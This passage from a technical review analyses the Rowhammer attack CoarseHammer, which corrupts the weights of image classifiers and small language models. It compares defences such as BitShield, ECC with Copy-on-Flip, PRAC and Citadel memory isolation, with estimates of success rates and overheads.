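Accepting any bit in a region also makes it much easier to find suitable memory. Suppose the attacker has templated m pages, each cell is flippable with probability p, and the model has L target bits spread over C pages. If the attacker divides the templated pages evenly among the target pages, each target page has m/C candidates and an average of L/C bits that would do. The chance that at least one candidate can flip a target bit is

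P(any) = 1 − (1 − p)^(mL/C).

An attack that needs r exact bits, each on a different page, has only m/r candidates for each bit and must match all of them. If mp/r is small, its chance is

P(exact) ≈ (mp/r)^r.

In the first section's example (0.01 flippable bits per million, one gigabyte templated), an attacker who needs one exact bit has a 0.26% chance of a match. If the attacker needs 28 exact bits, the average for an earlier attack on a small classifier, the chance is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³. For CoarseHammer, the probability of a match was between 94.8% and 100% across the six small networks. The 94.8% figure corresponds to about 1,100 target bits per page, or 3.4% of the page.

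Abumandour and colleagues also simulated complete attacks on such memory. CoarseHammer reduced models to random guessing in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks that target particular bits never did.

### Ten models on a real server

The researchers tested the whole attack on an Intel server with two DDR4 memory modules with the usual built-in Rowhammer protection. They templated 256 megabytes and hammered 32 pages each time the victim loaded its model. The table gives median results. Random guessing here means always choosing the most common class in the test set.

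| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random guessing | Target bits flipped per load (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 78.0% | 11.1% | 11.2% | 3.0 |
| ResNet18 | 95.9% | 10.1% | 11.2% | 13.9 |
| ResNet50 | 96.1% | 13.4% | 11.2% | 10.0 |
| DenseNet121 | 82.2% | 11.5% | 11.2% | 2.5 |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 5.3 |
| DS-CNN (speech) | 92.0% | 9.0% | 9.6% | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 129.7 |
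| Gemma-2-2B | 56.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 124.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 128.5 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 63.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 129.7 |

The attack reduced every model's median accuracy to at most 2.2 points above random guessing. The language models received far more useful bit flips because their normalisation tensors fill whole pages. The attack crashed the small networks in less than 3% of runs and never crashed a language model.

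The evidence comes from a single server with weak memory. The attacker has to know the shapes of the model's tensors, and the tensors have to be in main memory the attacker can reach. A service that keeps its whole model on a GPU or in a chip's internal memory would require a different attack.

### Would moving the weights help?

Abumandour and colleagues argue that HammerDodger and ObfusBFA would not stop CoarseHammer. Both move parameters so that an attacker's stored positions become wrong, and CoarseHammer does not use such positions. The researchers did not test either defence.

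Their argument is convincing for HammerDodger's shuffling. When it swaps two channels, it has to swap their biases too, but the biases stay in the same tensor, so a flip there still hits one of them. However, HammerDodger's regular check against reference images would probably detect a fall to random guessing and trigger a reload. The attacker could then hammer again, so the service might spend much of its time reloading.

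Some of the flips could in principle land harmlessly in the biases of ObfusBFA's dummy neurons, whose output the next layer ignores. But Yan and colleagues report that the inserted elements made up at most 0.5% of the parameters in three classifiers, so nearly every flip would still hit a real bias. In language models, they add dummy neurons only to the feed-forward parts, which leaves the normalisation tensors at their original size.

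The one way ObfusBFA might hinder CoarseHammer is by making it harder to predict which memory pages will hold the target tensors. CoarseHammer makes this prediction using a stand-in model with the same tensor shapes, and ObfusBFA's dummy neurons change some of these shapes at each load. The attack already copes with address space layout randomisation, which also moves the tensors, so only an experiment could show whether the extra variation matters.

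Yan and colleagues exclude attacks that flip random bits in weights or biases without considering what the hardware allows. CoarseHammer ran on real hardware, so that exclusion does not cover it. Their premise that a badly aimed flip does little harm therefore no longer holds for the weights of quantised models. Abumandour and colleagues cite earlier work in which blind Rowhammer flips degraded a classifier with 32-bit weights, so full-precision models may not be safe either.

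### Does code have the same weakness?

CoarseHammer flips bits only in data, so it does not affect the case for re-randomising code. The main evidence for re-randomising code is still the jump test, in which 99.8% of reversed jumps in OpenBLAS had no visible effect, and the estimate that a misplaced flip ruins a compiled model about 1% to 5% of the time.

A similar attack on code would need a region where a large share of flips do serious harm. Chen and colleagues scanned 13 compiled models for *BITSHIELD* and found no such region. Vulnerable bits occurred throughout the code and made up 2.88% of it on average and 4.79% at most. The closest known candidate is the matrix-multiplication routine in OpenBLAS, where reversing 10% to 20% of the branches destroyed most of a classifier's accuracy. Nobody appears to have published a scan of every bit in that routine, so an operator who relies on re-randomising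 OpenBLAS should consider running one.

### Crashes

ObfusBFA offers little protection against an attacker who wants to take a service offline rather than make it give wrong answers. Its search ignores bits that only cause crashes. Yan and colleagues also found that crashes became more frequent when they flipped neighbouring bits in padded code, though they do not say by how much.

A new layout moves the bits that cause crashes without reducing their number, so an attacker who flips bits blindly is about as likely to hit one as before. Updates help with recovery, because the new process starts from a clean file, but the attacker can then crash that process too, and each crash requires a full restart.

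### Readable builds, fast attacks and other memory

Updates also do little against the attackers described earlier who can read every new build, or who can learn the layout and flip the bit within the update interval T. CoarseHammer does not require knowledge of the layout and takes only about half a minute.

Re-randomisation also covers only the files that the operator rebuilds. For PyTorch, ObfusBFA rebuilds the mathematics library, OpenBLAS, but not PyTorch itself, the Python interpreter, the system libraries or the operating system. Rebuilding OpenBLAS therefore does not prevent the attack in *JITterFlip*, which targets the CPU code that submits work to the GPU.

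Re-randomising the model binary does not stop bit flips elsewhere in memory, which can do more harm than flips in the model. According to The Hacker News' *Phoenix RowHammer Attack Bypasses Advanced DDR5 Memory Protections in 109 Seconds* (2025), researchers at ETH Zürich and Google produced flips in SK Hynix's DDR5 memory, the generation after DDR4. Kaspersky's *Phoenix* reports that the attack worked on all 15 modules tested, and that the researchers used it to steal a private encryption key and to get around the Linux program that controls administrator rights. An attacker with administrator rights can read every new build or overwrite the model, however often it is re-randomised.

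### BitShield: checking the model as it runs

Stopping these attacks requires defences that do not depend on hiding memory locations. BitShield, which Chen and colleagues developed for compiled models, detects changes in code and weights.

The first part of BitShield calculates a checksum of the code before each layer of the network runs. A checksum is a short number that almost always changes when the data changes. If the checksum differs from the value stored at build time, BitShield deliberately crashes the program.

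This check alone is weak because the comparison is itself code in the same file. Chen and colleagues give an example in which one flipped bit makes a function return early, before it reaches the comparison. BitShield therefore has a second part, which checks whether the model is still reaching its decisions in the usual way:

1. The model produces its output y, a list of probabilities for the possible classes.
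2. BitShield measures how far y is from u, a list in which every class is equally likely, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. It calculates how strongly this distance depends on each weight in the last layer, and adds up the absolute values. Call the total G.
4. It raises an alarm if G is outside the normal range.

The operator runs the training data through the model before deployment to find the normal range. By default, the range extends from Gmin − 0.3(Gavg − Gmin) to Gmax + 0.3(Gmax − Gavg), where Gmin, Gavg and Gmax are the lowest, average and highest totals for the training data.

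BitShield ties the two parts together by scrambling the weights W that the second check uses. At build time it combines them with the correct checksum c₀ through XOR, an operation that flips each bit of one number wherever the other has a 1. At run time it applies XOR again with the current checksum c:

(W XOR c₀) XOR c = W only if c = c₀.

If someone has changed the code, the second check uses the wrong weights and will probably raise an alarm. An attacker who skips the first check therefore still has to get past the second.

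Chen and colleagues tested BitShield on ten compiled classifiers in simulated memory, against an attacker who knew the model, the memory and every detail of BitShield. They counted an attack as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least three percentage points without being detected. None of the 5,000 attacks on code succeeded, but 7.48% of the 2,500 attacks on weights did. In nearly half of the code attacks, the attacker could not find a usable bit. BitShield slowed the classifiers by 2.47% on average.

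Yan and colleagues compare BitShield and ObfusBFA on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. They report an overhead of 8.22% and a mitigation rate of 97.9% for BitShield, and a speed-up of 0.55% and a mitigation rate of 100% for ObfusBFA. Both BitShield figures match those Chen and colleagues had already published for that model, so the two defences may not have been tested side by side. The mitigation rates also measure different things. BitShield's rate averages attacks on code and weights, and it failed only against attacks on weights. Each defence stopped every attack on code in its own tests.

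BitShield's main drawback is reduced availability. Most misplaced flips in compiled code normally do nothing, but under BitShield any flip in the code changes the checksum and can stop the program, which helps an attacker who only wants crashes. BitShield also needs the training data, and its evaluation covers only classifiers compiled with TVM. Abumandour and colleagues point out that models that run in PyTorch remain unprotected. Nobody appears to have tested BitShield against CoarseHammer.

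BitShield should combine well with re-randomisation of compiled models, though the combination is untested. Both work through the compiler, and BitShield can calculate a new checksum for each build. The build system would have to insert the no-ops before calculating the checksum. The changing layout would hide the checks from an attacker who wants to disable them, and a failed check could trigger the next update immediately.

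### Hashing code pages from outside

For a shared library such as OpenBLAS, an operator could run a separate program that regularly hashes the library's code pages in memory and compares the hashes with those of a clean copy. (A hash is a checksum that is hard to forge.) An attacker would then have to disable this program as well as damage the library.

A processor core that can hash a gigabyte per second would check the 13 megabytes of OpenBLAS in about 13 milliseconds, so running the check every second would use about 1.3% of that core's time. Silent damage would then last about a second instead of up to ten minutes, which may still be long enough for an attacker who needs only one wrong answer.

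The checker has to read the copy that the service is executing. An ordinary file read usually returns that copy, because Linux serves it from the page cache. A checker that bypasses the cache and reads the disk would read clean code and miss the fault. The correct hashes should come from the machine that builds the library, since hashes calculated later on the affected machine might be computed from a damaged file.

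Hashing could also help against CoarseHammer. Abumandour and colleagues note that most existing defences for parameters protect only the ordinary weights, not the high-precision tensors. These tensors are small enough to check very often. In Llama-3.2-3B they total at most about 1.3 megabytes, which one core could hash in little more than a millisecond. They do not change while the model answers requests, so any change is a fault. The service could keep a spare copy and restore the damaged tensor without restarting.

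Hashing and re-randomisation complement each other. Hashing detects a flip at any position but doesn't make flips harder, so without a new layout, an attacker could repeat the same successful flip after every repair.

### Error-correcting memory

Servers usually have error-correcting (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits with each word of data (typically 64 bits). According to *Copy-on-Flip* (Di Dio, Koning and colleagues, 2023), the memory controller usually corrects one flipped bit in a word and detects two. Detecting two normally crashes the machine. Three flips in the same word may go unnoticed.

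ECC makes single-bit attacks such as FrameFlip much harder. In one gigabyte of templated memory as weak as the CoarseHammer server's, with 37.4 flippable bits per million, an attacker who needs to flip one exact bit can expect about ten matching pages. If ECC means that two other bits in the same word must also flip, the expected number falls to about 0.00003. CoarseHammer can use any word in a target tensor, so for tensors that fill whole pages, as in language models, the number is about 0.3. These estimates assume that cells are independent, although flips in real memory may cluster, and they ignore the direction of the flips and the check bits. They still show that ECC leaves CoarseHammer a far better chance than an attack on one exact bit.

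Attacks on ECC memory now work in practice. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered cryptographic keys in a server's memory so that the server accepted messages without a valid signature. The abstract describes this as the first complete attack on Intel servers with DDR4 ECC memory, in this case from Hynix. DDR5 adds error correction inside the memory chip, but *Phoenix* found that this does not stop Rowhammer either.

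Copy-on-Flip strengthens ECC by using corrected errors as a warning. An attacker who wants three flips in one word has to find them one at a time during templating, and the memory controller reports each correction to the operating system. Copy-on-Flip marks a page after its first flip, and after the second it moves the data elsewhere and takes the page out of use, before the attacker can find a third. Di Dio and colleagues measured an overhead below 1.5% on typical programs and up to about 11% on a fully loaded web server.

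Copy-on-Flip may be the best of these measures to combine with re-randomisation, because it destroys the attacker's template, which otherwise survives every update. The operator could also use the reports of corrected errors to decide when to re-randomise early or move the service to another machine. However, Copy-on-Flip requires changes to the Linux kernel and does not prevent crashes. An attacker can still hammer ECC memory blindly until two bits flip in one word, which takes down every service on the machine.

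### Counting activations in DDR5

The DDR5 standard now includes per-row activation counting (PRAC), which addresses the cause of Rowhammer. The memory chip counts how often a program accesses each row and acts before the accesses can flip bits in nearby rows. If PRAC works as intended, it protects weights, code, keys and the operating system.

Few operators can rely on PRAC yet. *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (Saxena, Wang and Daglis, 2024) says that manufacturers can choose whether to include PRAC and that widespread adoption is unlikely. According to the paper, PRAC increases the chip's area by 9% and slows down memory, because every access to a row also has to update a counter.

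PRAC also requires new memory. For existing DDR5 modules, Phoenix recommends refreshing the memory three times as often, which stopped the flips on the test systems (The Hacker News, 2025). The extra refreshes use more power and leave less time for normal accesses. An operator can combine either measure with re-randomisation without changing the model service, and re-randomisation would still make any remaining flips harder to exploit.

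### Keeping processes apart in memory

Rowhammer flips bits only in nearby memory rows, so an operating system can stop one process from damaging another by keeping their data far enough apart. Saxena and colleagues compare three such systems. Their own, Citadel, reserves memory for each process in blocks of 16 rows and leaves two rows at the edge of a block empty, so that any flips land where there is no data.

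| System | What it separates | Memory lost or left idle |
|---|---|---|
| ZebRAM | Every row of data | 50%, or 67% with two empty rows between data rows |
| Siloz | Virtual machines | 33% on average in a test with ordinary processes |
| Citadel | Processes, or parts of them | 7.4% on average, 15.8% at most |

Abumandour and colleagues cite an average of 7.2% from the later, published version of the Citadel paper. Citadel did not measurably slow programs down. The comparison is somewhat unfair to *Siloz*. Cloud providers would use it to protect whole virtual machines from one another, and virtual machines fill its large blocks of memory better than single processes do.

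Citadel would stop CoarseHammer, attacks on code, and blind attempts to crash another process, even if the attacker knew the layout perfectly. It also gives each process its own copy of a shared library, so the attacker and the victim would no longer share a physical copy of OpenBLAS.

The operator has to change the Linux kernel and rely on Citadel having the correct row layout for the memory chips. On servers with more complicated layouts, Saxena and colleagues expect the overhead to approach 25%. Future memory may also need more than two empty rows, and with four, the average overhead rose to 9%.

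Where Citadel's isolation works, re-randomisation adds little protection against Rowhammer from other processes. The two are mainly alternatives, and re-randomisation is easier for a customer who rents a machine and cannot change its kernel. Neither protects a service from a customer's plug-in that runs inside the same process. To do so, Citadel would have to give the plug-in separate memory, and re-randomisation fails if the plug-in can read the code next to it.
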